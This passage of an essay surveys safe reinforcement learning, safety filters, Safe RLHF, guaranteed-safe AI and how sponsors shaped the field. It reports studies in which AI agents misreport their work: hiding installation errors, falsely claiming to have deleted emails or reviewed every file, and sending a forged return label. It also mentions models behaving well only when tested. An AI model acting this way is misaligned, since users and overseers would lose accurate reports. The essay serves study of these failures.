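In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user, a failed installation with hidden errors is worth −6, and not trying at all is worth 0. If a user who sees no messages thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, the silent result looks worth 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, so the user prefers it to a visible failure at −5. The user would prefer the visible failure only if they thought the chance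 of a hidden one was above 83%.

Lang and colleagues measure the error like this:

overestimation = the larger of 0 and (apparent value − true value)

In the example, the overestimation is −0.6 − (−6) = 5.4. They define "deceptive inflation" as a policy causing more overestimation, on average, than the best policy while also looking better to the evaluator. The other fault is "overjustification", in which the system sacrifices real value to keep the evaluator from underrating it, for instance by filling the screen with unwanted detail. They proved that if training on incomplete observations favours a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favoured policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, without random noise.

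Training on human feedback is mathematically close to Ornik and Topcu's work because the reward in both depends on an observer's belief. Ornik and Topcu designed that dependence deliberately, whereas it is a side effect of training on human feedback.

### Why a failure set misses a false belief

Suppose a warehouse robot breaks a crate and tells its supervisor that the crate is intact. The robot, the crate and the shelves are in the same positions as if it had told the truth. A failure set defined over physical states therefore treats the two cases alike, as does any filter built from it. A designer can forbid breaking crates, but that rule doesn't cover what the robot reports afterwards.

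A constrained Markov decision process is more flexible because its costs need not be physical. But if the supervisor assigns the cost after reading the report, a successful lie will incur no cost.

An obvious reply is to add the supervisor's belief to the state. The failure set could then include states in which the crate is broken and the supervisor believes it is intact, and researchers could use the usual methods to find a policy that avoids them.

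In *Deception Game* (2023), Hu, Zhang and colleagues studied a self-driving car that cannot tell whether a person crossing the road is on foot or riding a Segway, which can move much faster. They combined the car's physical state with its belief about the person, then used reachability analysis to plan for someone who might move ambiguously to mislead it. In 1,000 simulated trials, the car had no failures and took 4.7 seconds on average to finish. A method that always guarded against both possibilities also had no failures but took 6.3 seconds, and one that acted on its best guess failed 11% of the time. When the person behaved in ways that the planner had excluded as too unlikely, the car's failure rate rose to 3.3%.

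Here again, deception is the other side's tactic, and the car's belief is at risk. Hu and colleagues also defined the failure set in terms of "only the *physical state*". Their work shows that the mathematics can handle beliefs, but protecting a supervisor from deception would take much more.

Someone would first have to decide which of the supervisor's beliefs matter, and give the filter facts about the crate that don't come from the robot's report. The filter would also need to predict how a sentence, a picture or a silence changes the supervisor's belief. Nobody has a reliable equation for how a tired supervisor reads a long report. Lang and colleagues point out that these beliefs differ from person to person, and that in complicated settings nobody forms a belief about the whole state. They suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that affect the reward.

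Even a short list of beliefs makes the problem large. Ornik and Topcu's 25 squares became 625 states once they added the adversary's belief about the machine's position. A supervisor who either believes or disbelieves each of 30 statements could have any of more than a billion combinations of beliefs.

Planning for the worst case, as reachability analysis does, creates another difficulty. If the designer assumes that the supervisor might misunderstand any report, the filter will block every report and leave the supervisor uninformed. The designer therefore has to assume some limit on misunderstanding, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

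Knowing the evaluator's beliefs exactly would not always be enough. Lang and colleagues tried four small simulated cases in which ordinary training failed to find the best policy. When they built the evaluator's beliefs into the training, it found the best policy in three of the four, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining case, the feedback didn't contain enough information to show what the evaluator wanted. They also proved that when the feedback does contain enough information, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in what the system learns.

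### How often do AI systems mislead their users?

Recent tests avoid the problem of measuring beliefs by comparing what a system reports with a record of what it did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 477 everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task included pressure, such as a conflicting order from an authority, a damaged file or a limit on searches, but the model could always respond honestly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine, judged each run against the record three times. It counted a report as deceptive if the report materially misled the user, regardless of intent, and did not count failures that the model admitted.

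The rate ranged from none of 472 judged runs for Claude Opus 5 to 114 of 459, or 25%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search allowance before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. In another task, models had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One model told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own "return label", sent that instead and reported success. The second model got the higher score for completing the task, so training on that score would reward lying.

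Models can make false claims about their work without being pressured to. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that were small enough to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the model saw even one line that appeared only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the model falsely claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Models that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as models that opened every file.

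Claude Opus 5, which had a perfect record in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 36 of 100 runs here. The tasks and judging rules differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a developer who had seen only the earlier result would have trusted the model far too much.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of pressure more directly by running 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one with an added pressure or temptation. On the longest kind of task, Grok 4.5's rate of deception rose from 3% to almost 100%, and Claude Opus 5's from 58% to 83%.

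Existing safety methods could also make some of these comparisons with a record. A shield could block the sentence "I read every file" unless the log showed that the system had opened them all, and it would not need a model of the user's beliefs. A rule against leaving out something important would be much harder to write, because someone would have to specify in advance what was important.

This research had different sponsors from the work on deceptive robots. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supported the off-switch research, helped fund the work by Lang and colleagues. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it funded the file-review study with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Five of the eight people who built the test with shopping and email tasks worked for eBay.

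## Can the same definitions cover household robots and language models?

A household robot can avoid every collision and still cause damage. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) note that people commonly equate robot safety with avoiding collisions, and they list failures that this view misses: coffee overflows because the robot pours too fast, dishes fall when it pulls out a mug, and sweets spill when it lifts an open bag by the wrong end.

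Reachability analysis could prevent such failures if it were given the failure set and equations for how the objects move. But nobody has good equations for a soft bag of Skittles, and the robot's cameras can't see the Skittles inside. Nakamura and colleagues therefore had the robot use images to learn the failure set and how the objects move.

### Learning what a spill looks like

They first trained a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images and the robot's joint readings into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how each action will change those numbers. They then labelled images as acceptable or as failures and trained a classifier to give positive values to acceptable latent states and negative values to failures. The rest is ordinary reachability analysis, with the latent state in place of the physical state and the world model's predictions in place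 of equations of motion. The latent state has hundreds of numbers or more, far too many for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning to approximate the safety margin, V. This training took place entirely in the world model's predictions, so it required no more spills by the real robot.

In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter received only images and the car's heading. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed dangers and false alarms, was 0.984. A similar filter given the car's true position scored 0.987.

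In the second test, a simulated robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The robot toppled at least one red block in 36% of 50 trials without a filter and in 20% with it. In one example, the filter detected the danger at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they finished falling at step 28. Another filter, which estimated the probability of failure, did worse. At its stricter setting, the robot still toppled blocks in 22% of trials and failed to lift the green one in another 70%.

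The last experiment used a real robot arm and a bag of Skittles. To produce a bad policy safely, Nakamura and colleagues trained it to imitate people lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. Adding the filter reduced that to 4 of 15, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The filter also did not interfere with a good policy. Fifteen runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but spills were clearly rarer and smaller with the filter.

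Nakamura and colleagues give the 0.984 and the 63.6% in the same sentence of their introduction. The 0.984 is a collision result for the car and the obstacle, and only the 63.6% concerns spills.

For the Skittles, the researchers labelled visible failures by hand in 1,300 recordings. This was uncontroversial because a spilled sweet is easy to recognise. In 150 of the recordings, someone deliberately picked up the bag badly and spilled the contents. The method needs such examples because the filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict. Spills are easy to stage, but nobody would collect examples of a serious failure, such as a robot scalding a child, in the same way.

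The filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but failed with ordinary and peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal assurance of safety, because the world model, the classifier and the approximation of V can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution would assure safety only in the robot's "representation of the world".

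### When the robot's predictions are wrong

Later work has found specific ways this can go wrong. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model predicted that a robot entering an unfamiliar, dangerous region would teleport to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction lets the robot go ahead. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each prediction with what the robot then observes, and making the filter more cautious when the two have differed.

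More caution doesn't help when the latent state has lost the relevant information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent state. If the network discards information about the small gap at the top of an open bag, the filter has to either block both open and closed bags or allow both.

Building a separate classifier for every possible household accident would also be a lot of work. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a single filter that accepts constraints in ordinary language and performs about as well as filters built for one constraint each. However, the filter doesn't guarantee that the robot will satisfy the constraints, performs worse on unfamiliar ones, and handles only a few types, such as avoiding or approaching an object.

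These filters do extend the definition of safety beyond collisions, but harm is still a state that someone can recognise in a picture.

### Helpfulness as a reward, harm as a cost

Language models have no position or speed, but researchers have applied constrained optimisation to them almost unchanged. Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback commonly ask people which of two answers is better. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed plan would be more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so a person who has to pick one answer must weigh helpfulness against harm.

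Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge the two qualities separately. They trained a reward model, R, on the judgements of helpfulness and a cost model, C, on the judgements of harm. For a prompt x and an answer y, the problem they wanted to solve was to

maximise the average of R(y, x)

subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer

A cost above zero means that the answer is harmful. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced the second line with a limit on the average:

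(average of C(y, x)) + d ≤ 0

The number d is a safety margin, which was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two. This constrained Markov decision process is unusual because very harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset a harmful one. When a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a careful run can't offset a later crash. But nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 average −0.8, which meets the first-round limit.

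During training, the algorithm raises the weight on cost when the average exceeds the limit and lowers it when the average is well below the limit. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights. With extreme weights, the model lost either helpfulness or harmlessness, and with moderate ones it still did worse than with the adjustable weight. Achiam and colleagues had seen similar results with their simulated ant.

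Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts at the start and 2.45% after three rounds of training. Human evaluators also found the final model considerably more helpful. From the second round on, the researchers wrote new prompts to provoke bad behaviour and added them to the training.

The failure set has become a list of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations, self-harm, animal abuse and "controversial topics, politics". An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Seventy annotators, hired through a local data company, applied the list. To get the job, they had to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time, and the researchers checked a tenth of each batch against the same standard, so in practice the research team decided what counted as harm.

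The annotators didn't always agree with one another. They agreed on safety 66.53% of the time, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference, so they still disagreed about safety in roughly a third of cases. Dai and colleagues reasonably present separate judgements as an improvement, not as a solution to disagreement about harm. The fall to 2.45% is strong evidence that the training worked by the annotators' standard. It can't show whether the 14 categories were the right ones, because the researchers wrote many of the test prompts around the same list.

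The method also scores one answer at a time. An annotator sees a question and a reply, but not what the user does next. A reply that looks harmless on its own may therefore have a low cost, even if it is part of a long conversation that gradually encourages someone to stop taking their medicine. Dai and colleagues list longer conversations as future work.

### From averages to certificates

Several follow-ups replace the limit on average cost with a stricter requirement. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which is designed to give a guarantee with high statistical confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that also accept images.

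Language-model researchers have also adopted the vocabulary of certification. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty. Such a certificate can cover only the cost that the method measures. In the original work, the cost model identified harmful answers correctly about 85% of the time in the last two rounds, so a proof that a chatbot keeps this cost low wouldn't rule out dangerous answers that the cost model misjudged.

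### A safety filter for conversation

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that a chatbot's answers should not be judged in isolation, because its words, like a driver's acceleration, can do no immediate harm but make a later accident unavoidable. Both had worked on safety filters for robots, and Fisac had led the research on the quadrotor that learned to fly near the floor.

In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot could say "take a bowl", which is harmless unless the child takes a metal one and puts it in the microwave. A safety filter would predict this danger and change the sentence to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

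Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times. In their mathematics, people's values belong in the objective, and people's needs are constraints that the system must never break. Failures include injury, financial ruin, social exclusion and psychological harm, a much broader range than a list of positions and speeds. A chatbot can't observe most of these failures, so Bajcsy and Fisac replace the true failure set with the set of internal states in which the AI infers that a failure may have occurred.

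The AI could learn what belongs in this set in four ways:

| Source | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factory rules | society and the system's designers | a ban on racist replies |
| Common sense | the AI, from its general training | people don't want to be electrocuted |
| Direct feedback | the user | a severe food allergy |
| "Need reading" | the AI, from the user's behaviour | a topic that upsets someone because of past trauma |

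Bajcsy and Fisac offer a small demonstration of common sense, in which GPT-4 read a conversation about making popcorn and noticed that nobody had checked whether the bowl was microwave-safe. They call this evidence anecdotal.

The filter has a fallback policy designed only for safety, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after a proposed reply, and a rule for replacing replies that fail the check. The best fallback is computed from a game between the AI and an imaginary adversary who chooses the worst thing the person might plausibly do. The AI is proven never to enter the inferred failure set if the conversation starts in a state the monitor correctly classifies as safe and the person behaves within the predicted limits.

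The guarantee then depends on those limits. If they allow the child to do anything, including ignore the warning, the chatbot can't safely mention a bowl and so can't help with lunch. If they exclude too much, the guarantee won't cover the child who needed it. Mobileye faced the same choice when it had to assume how hard the car in front might brake, but a regulator can measure braking more easily than how a child will respond to a warning.

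The theorem's guarantee also depends on how accurately the AI models the person. If a chatbot humiliates someone but fails to detect it, the chatbot has still stayed outside the failure set it inferred. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that learned components will probably limit designers to statistical assurances, which allow rare disasters. They also worry that someone could use the same conversation-planning ability to manipulate users, but argue that a safety filter's predictions are less useful for this because it considers every plausible reaction without estimating which is likely.

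### Testing filters where the harm is measurable

The proposal did not test a working filter. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) later tested guardrails of this kind, which learn from text to recognize unsafe proposed actions and replace them with recoveries instead of just refusing. In one test setting, driving, the researchers could compare the guardrail with a nearly ideal filter that had access to the true state of the simulated world. No simulator records as reliably whether a conversation has harmed someone.

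Software agents are a promising middle case. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) treats a language model as the controller and the software it operates as the machine under control. The researchers used a scripted agent's logs to build a filter that bounds the risk of irreversible harm, then tested it with that agent and three language models. The bound is meant to hold for any agent whose actions pass through the filter. Computers keep good records, so a failure set is much easier to define for deleted files or unauthorised payments than for hurt feelings.

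### World model, specification, verifier

The most ambitious version of this approach would require developers to prove that an advanced AI system is safe before using it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with aircraft and nuclear plants, which must meet strict standards before they may operate. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent researchers who have warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

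These researchers want proofs partly because a system could have the wrong goals or deceive people. They argue that testing can't rule out that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. They also point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. So they adopted the certification framing because of problems that safe reinforcement learning had mostly left out.

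A guaranteed safe system has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier checks what the AI does.

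The specification takes over from the failure set, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank eight ways of providing one, from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything people might want. They didn't rank the methods described above, but some of them correspond roughly to the lower levels:

| Level | Specification | Similar example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the intuitions of a group of human judges | annotators rating a chatbot's answers |
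| 2 | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | the robot filter that accepts constraints in words |
| 3 | handwritten rules for properties that are easy to formalise | a quadrotor's floor and ceiling |
| 4 | formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | a reachability formula with a learned "spill" classifier |

The higher levels call for specifications that cover far more of what people care about, or that an AI assembles from parts people have checked. None of the work described here reaches those levels. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a household robot shows how difficult reaching them would be. The robot's specification includes the plain-English requirement of "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which someone would have to turn into mathematics.

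The same definitions describe the difficulty well for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the world. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid this dependence, but someone would then need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases. A simpler proxy for harm may work until a capable system optimises against it, as happened with the average-speed reward on the on-ramp.

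They mainly reply that other approaches also require specifying what the AI should do, so the problem isn't unique to theirs. They expect better AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. They also suggest starting with narrow tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This is sensible, but it postpones the problem of specifying what a household robot should do.

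Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. But if the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps gives only about 37% confidence (0.999^1000), so a long-lasting guarantee needs an extremely accurate model. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. It wouldn't show that people could inspect those models, however, and they concede that an accurate model of human behaviour might itself amount to a general AI. They suggest instead listing everything a person might do and proving safety for all of it, which raises the problem of the child and the bowl again.

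### What happened to the British programme

Dalrymple pursued the idea with money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. The agency made him director of a programme now worth £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. He planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

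In late 2025, ARIA dropped an £18 million project to develop the specialised AI and put the money into general tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled a second round of work on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the archived calls on the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the earlier applications would have been energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA says it changed the plan because AI had advanced faster than it expected and high-risk systems had become openly available without any gatekeeper.

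Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to prove that important software and hardware are secure, including code used on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027.

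Cybersecurity suits the method because engineers can often state the requirement exactly, for example that a program never reads another program's memory. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, as proof that the approach can work in principle. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, started HACMS while at DARPA. A civilian programme that grew out of concern about advanced AI has therefore moved towards a problem that military researchers had already made tractable.

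The revised plan does take the choice of specification seriously. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme is about how to help people express requirements they have never put into words, and how to fairly combine the views of groups who disagree about acceptable risk. But ARIA has funded this as a research question, and the proofs will first benefit systems with requirements that engineers already know how to write.

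## Did the money cause the framing?

ARIA's civilian programme turned towards provable software, which is slight evidence against the idea that defense offices and car companies gave safe reinforcement learning its framing. But one programme can't settle a causal question, and historians of physics have argued over a very similar one for almost forty years.

In "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987), Paul Forman argued that military money had redirected American physics after the Second World War. He wrote that physicists believed they were still choosing their own problems, but that they had turned towards the techniques and devices the armed services wanted. Daniel Kevles replied in "Cold War and Hot Physics" (1990) that this argument assumes there was a truer physics and that the military led physicists away from it. Nobody can observe what the same physicists would have done with other sponsors.

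Kevles's objection also applies to safe reinforcement learning, but it is weaker there because the field has cases we can compare. Some researchers never had military or automotive funding, and others used the same mathematics to study agents with misspecified goals.

### Where the mathematics came from

The case for military influence is strongest for reachability analysis. Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of pursuit games in the early 1950s at RAND, which was then funded mostly by the Air Force. In his best-known problem, the "homicidal chauffeur", a driver tries to run down a pedestrian. The car is faster, but only the pedestrian can turn on the spot. The driver wins by getting within a fixed distance of the pedestrian, and Isaacs wanted to know which starting positions let the pedestrian escape forever.

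A reachability filter solves a version of the homicidal chauffeur game from the pedestrian's side. The disturbance takes the chauffeur's role, and the positions from which the chauffeur wins become the failure set. This method defines harm as a set of positions partly because military researchers had been studying how to hit targets.

Constrained Markov decision processes have a more mixed history, both military and civilian. In 1944 the French engineer Pierre Massé studied how much water to leave in a reservoir for later. In summer 1950 the Office of Naval Research brought the economists Kenneth Arrow and Jacob Marschak to RAND to work on military stocks. With the mathematician Theodore Harris, they modelled when to reorder supplies as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The historian Klein (2007) writes that dynamic programming, which solves such problems by working backwards from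 the end, was "being forged in military decision science" from the late 1940s. But Ronald Howard, who invented one of the standard algorithms, recalled that he began by asking which customers Sears should send its catalogues to.

Researchers were adding constraints to Markov decision problems by the 1960s. *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* (1965), co-written by the statistician Cyrus Derman, showed that linear programming could handle large numbers of side constraints that dynamic programming handled badly. The Army, Navy, Air Force and NASA supported a related report by Derman, *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes* (1966). The Air Force, NASA and the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF) helped pay for Kushner and Kleinman's *Mathematical Programming and the Control of Markov Chains* (1970). A later report by Nafeh, *Markov Decision Processes with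 Policy Constraints*, lists contacts at DARPA and the Office of Naval Research.

So the main rival explanation, that the framing was inherited from older disciplines, does not rule out military money. But the harm in this older work was rarely a collision. *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* credits Aurel Lazar and a colleague with using the method to maximize traffic through a communications network. Eitan Altman, who worked at a French public research institute, wrote his standard 1999 book with similar problems in mind, such as delays and lost data.

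A small example shows how well the method suits networks. Suppose a transmitter has two settings. The fast one sends 10 packets per millisecond but keeps 50 waiting in a queue on average, and the slow one sends 6 and keeps 10 waiting. The average queue may not exceed 30. If x is the share of time in the fast setting, the problem is to

maximise 10x + 6(1 − x) subject to 50x + 10(1 − x) ≤ 30

The answer is x = 0.5, which sends 8 packets per millisecond. Alternating between the two settings is sensible for a network. But if the packets were deliveries and the queue were crashes, the same solution would have a courier company's robots drive recklessly half the time. Someone trying to prevent collisions would probably not have invented this formalism, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning more likely adopted it because it already existed and came with algorithms.

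Risk-sensitive control, another ancestor of the field, didn't begin with collisions either. In 1972 Howard and James Matheson published a method for decision makers who dislike uncertainty. Instead of the average total reward R, it maximises

−(1/θ) × log(average of exp(−θR))

where a larger θ means more caution. With θ = 0.1, a policy that always earns 10 scores 10. A policy that earns 13 nine times in ten and loses 10 otherwise has a higher average, 10.7, but scores only about 6.6. Harm here is a bad total, wherever the machine happens to be. Matheson's employer, the Stanford Research Institute, did plenty of military work, but the formula comes from economists' ideas about how people value money.

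### OpenAI and the vase

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016 by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, supervising a system when human judgement is expensive, safe exploration, and conditions that change after training. It classed side effects and reward hacking as problems of wrong objectives, and safe exploration as a problem of systems that have the right objective but behave badly while learning. Wrong goals and collisions were therefore parts of the same subject, and people who worked on one would at least have read about the other.

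Three years later the paper's first author, Dario Amodei, introduced Safety Gym with his OpenAI colleagues Alex Ray and Joshua Achiam. They proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safe exploration. Safety Gym had 18 test environments in which a simulated robot had to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. The designers supplied the reward for each task and the cost for each kind of accident.

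OpenAI had no evident need to please the Pentagon or a car maker. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals, had promised it $30 million in 2017. Yet OpenAI and a researcher who had put reward hacking on the field's agenda still proposed to standardise a formalism that takes the goal as given.

Some of the obstacles in Safety Gym are vases. "Concrete Problems" used a broken vase as an example of a harm that the designer had forgotten to mention. In Safety Gym, the designer specifies a cost for touching a vase. That turns an open problem about what people want into one that an algorithm can work on, but it removes the difficulty that the vase originally illustrated.

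OpenAI still had the goal in mind when it announced Safety Gym, and it proposed later work combining the method with human preferences, for both rewards and costs. The narrow framing looks like a division of labour, which is how researchers normally make progress. It becomes a problem if most researchers then work only on the part with the benchmark.

European researchers with public grants used the same framing. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) wrote *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* with funding from the European Research Council and the Dutch research council. They trained a "guide" policy in simulation to explore without incurring costs, before it had any task. A second policy, the student, then learned the real task. Whenever the student incurred a cost, the guide took control for the rest of that run. In the Safety Gym tests, their method was one of only two that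 kept costs within the limit throughout training.

Teaching safety before choosing a goal separates safety from the goal as completely as possible, but it works only if the same things are harmful in every task. That assumption is reasonable for a robot avoiding hazards on a map, but a robot that clears rubble and one that tidies a museum need different rules about breaking things.

Yang and colleagues open with the example of a recommender system that suggests extremist content, but they test their method on robots that avoid hazards and vases. That change could have happened without a sponsor asking for it, because the robot tasks were available in Safety Gym and other researchers had published results to compare with.

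A newer example is *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* by Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), who worked mostly at KU Leuven in Belgium with university, Flemish, European and Swedish funding. Their simulated vehicle chooses whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction, and learns how likely each is to stay safe from start to finish. This matters because the small risks of single steps add up.

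In half of the runs on the larger map, schoolchildren and other pedestrians block the shortest route, so the vehicle has to take a long detour. It must also stay out of a military zone. When the vehicle learned the risks while learning to drive, it committed 87% fewer violations than a version without a shield and 83% fewer than one with a limit on expected cost. An action is unsafe if it takes the vehicle into a forbidden square, and the goal is another square, with a reward of 1.

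These comparisons are imperfect. One member of the Dutch team had support from Xidian University, which began as a school for Chinese army radio operators, and the Swedish money came from a Wallenberg programme whose industrial participants include Saab and Volvo. But it is implausible that these connections led the Belgians to treat running over pedestrians as unsafe. The framing hardly differed between the OpenAI, Dutch and Belgian work, despite their different sponsors.

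Comparing work funded by the same sponsor also favours the rival explanation. DeepDrive's car-industry money helped pay for both constrained learning and the off-switch research, and DARPA supported work on inferring a driver's goals in 2004. These cases rule out a strict requirement to use one framing, but a sponsor could still have preferred one and spent most of its money on it.

### A new sponsor and a new programme

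The NSF created something close to a natural experiment on this question in February 2023, when it announced a planned $20 million programme on safe learning systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a related foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the programme as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". If sponsors determine framings, research funded by a sponsor worried about misaligned AI should differ noticeably from research funded by defense and automotive sponsors.

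NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), allowed for it. The call lists systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that developers must prevent, which is a good description of the car that stops on the ramp. It also invites methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, which an alignment researcher could have taken to include looking for deception.

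The rules for applicants pushed in the opposite direction. Every proposal had to define precisely what safety meant for the system, list the assumptions about the system's surroundings, and explain how the researchers would show that it met the definition. NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked a required section on any of these points. Even a team that wanted to study how people fail to specify what they want would have had to start with a precise definition of safety. Larger projects, worth up to $1.5 million, also had to include experiments on a real learning system.

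The NSF call resembles DARPA's Assured Autonomy more than one might expect from a civilian agency and a foundation worried about AI risk. For DARPA, Neema had asked for guarantees in "adversarial environments", whereas NSF ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. That difference reflects the military's interest in enemies, but both calls required a precise specification.

NSF made 11 awards in the first round, worth $10.9 million. The agency's one-paragraph summaries suggest this rough grouping:

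| What the project mainly tries to do | Universities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep robots, vehicles or power systems safe | Princeton; Virginia Tech and Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska and Augusta | 5 |
| Provide safety guarantees for learning systems in general | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania and Berkeley | 3 |
| Detect data unlike the training data | Wisconsin | 1 |
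| Keep generative AI to intended or permitted behaviour | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois | 2 |

Another reader might classify two or three of these differently. The first Pennsylvania project, for instance, includes robotics researchers, and the Wisconsin methods could apply to a driverless car. But only the last two are clearly about what AI systems ought to do. Researchers at Harvard proposed checks to keep systems like ChatGPT to their intended behaviour. The UCLA team mentions human values and social norms, though it too plans to verify and enforce constraints. None of the summaries mentions a faulty reward function or a system that deceives its supervisors.

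Some of the awards look familiar. The Illinois team is designing "Data-enabled Simplex", whose name recalls the backup-controller design from the Pentagon-sponsored centre at Carnegie Mellon. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reports that the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory took part in two of the winning projects.

The abstract of the Nebraska and Augusta project, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, gives "collisions to other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians" as examples of hazards. The researchers are developing a logic that can express both whether a system is safe and how safe, and will test it on small autonomous cars. The abstract credits the partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy, so a foundation worried about advanced AI supported research that used driving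 as its example.

A later NSF award, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, funded tools from control theory and formal methods. The lead researcher, Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech, had earlier won an Army young investigator award. His abstract repeats the funding call almost word for word in places, including the complaint that researchers evaluate ordinary systems "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set". Widder and colleagues found that applicants for military funding learned the sponsor's language, and the same thing happened here with a civilian sponsor, so the wording is poor evidence of what anyone believed.

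### Why didn't the topics change more?

The simplest answer is that scientists are hard to move to new topics. In "The Elasticity of Science" (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular subjects. Scientists were more likely to apply when the subject was close to their previous work, and even a small change of topic took a substantial amount of expected funding. If computing is similar, a new $20 million programme will mostly attract people who already work on related topics.

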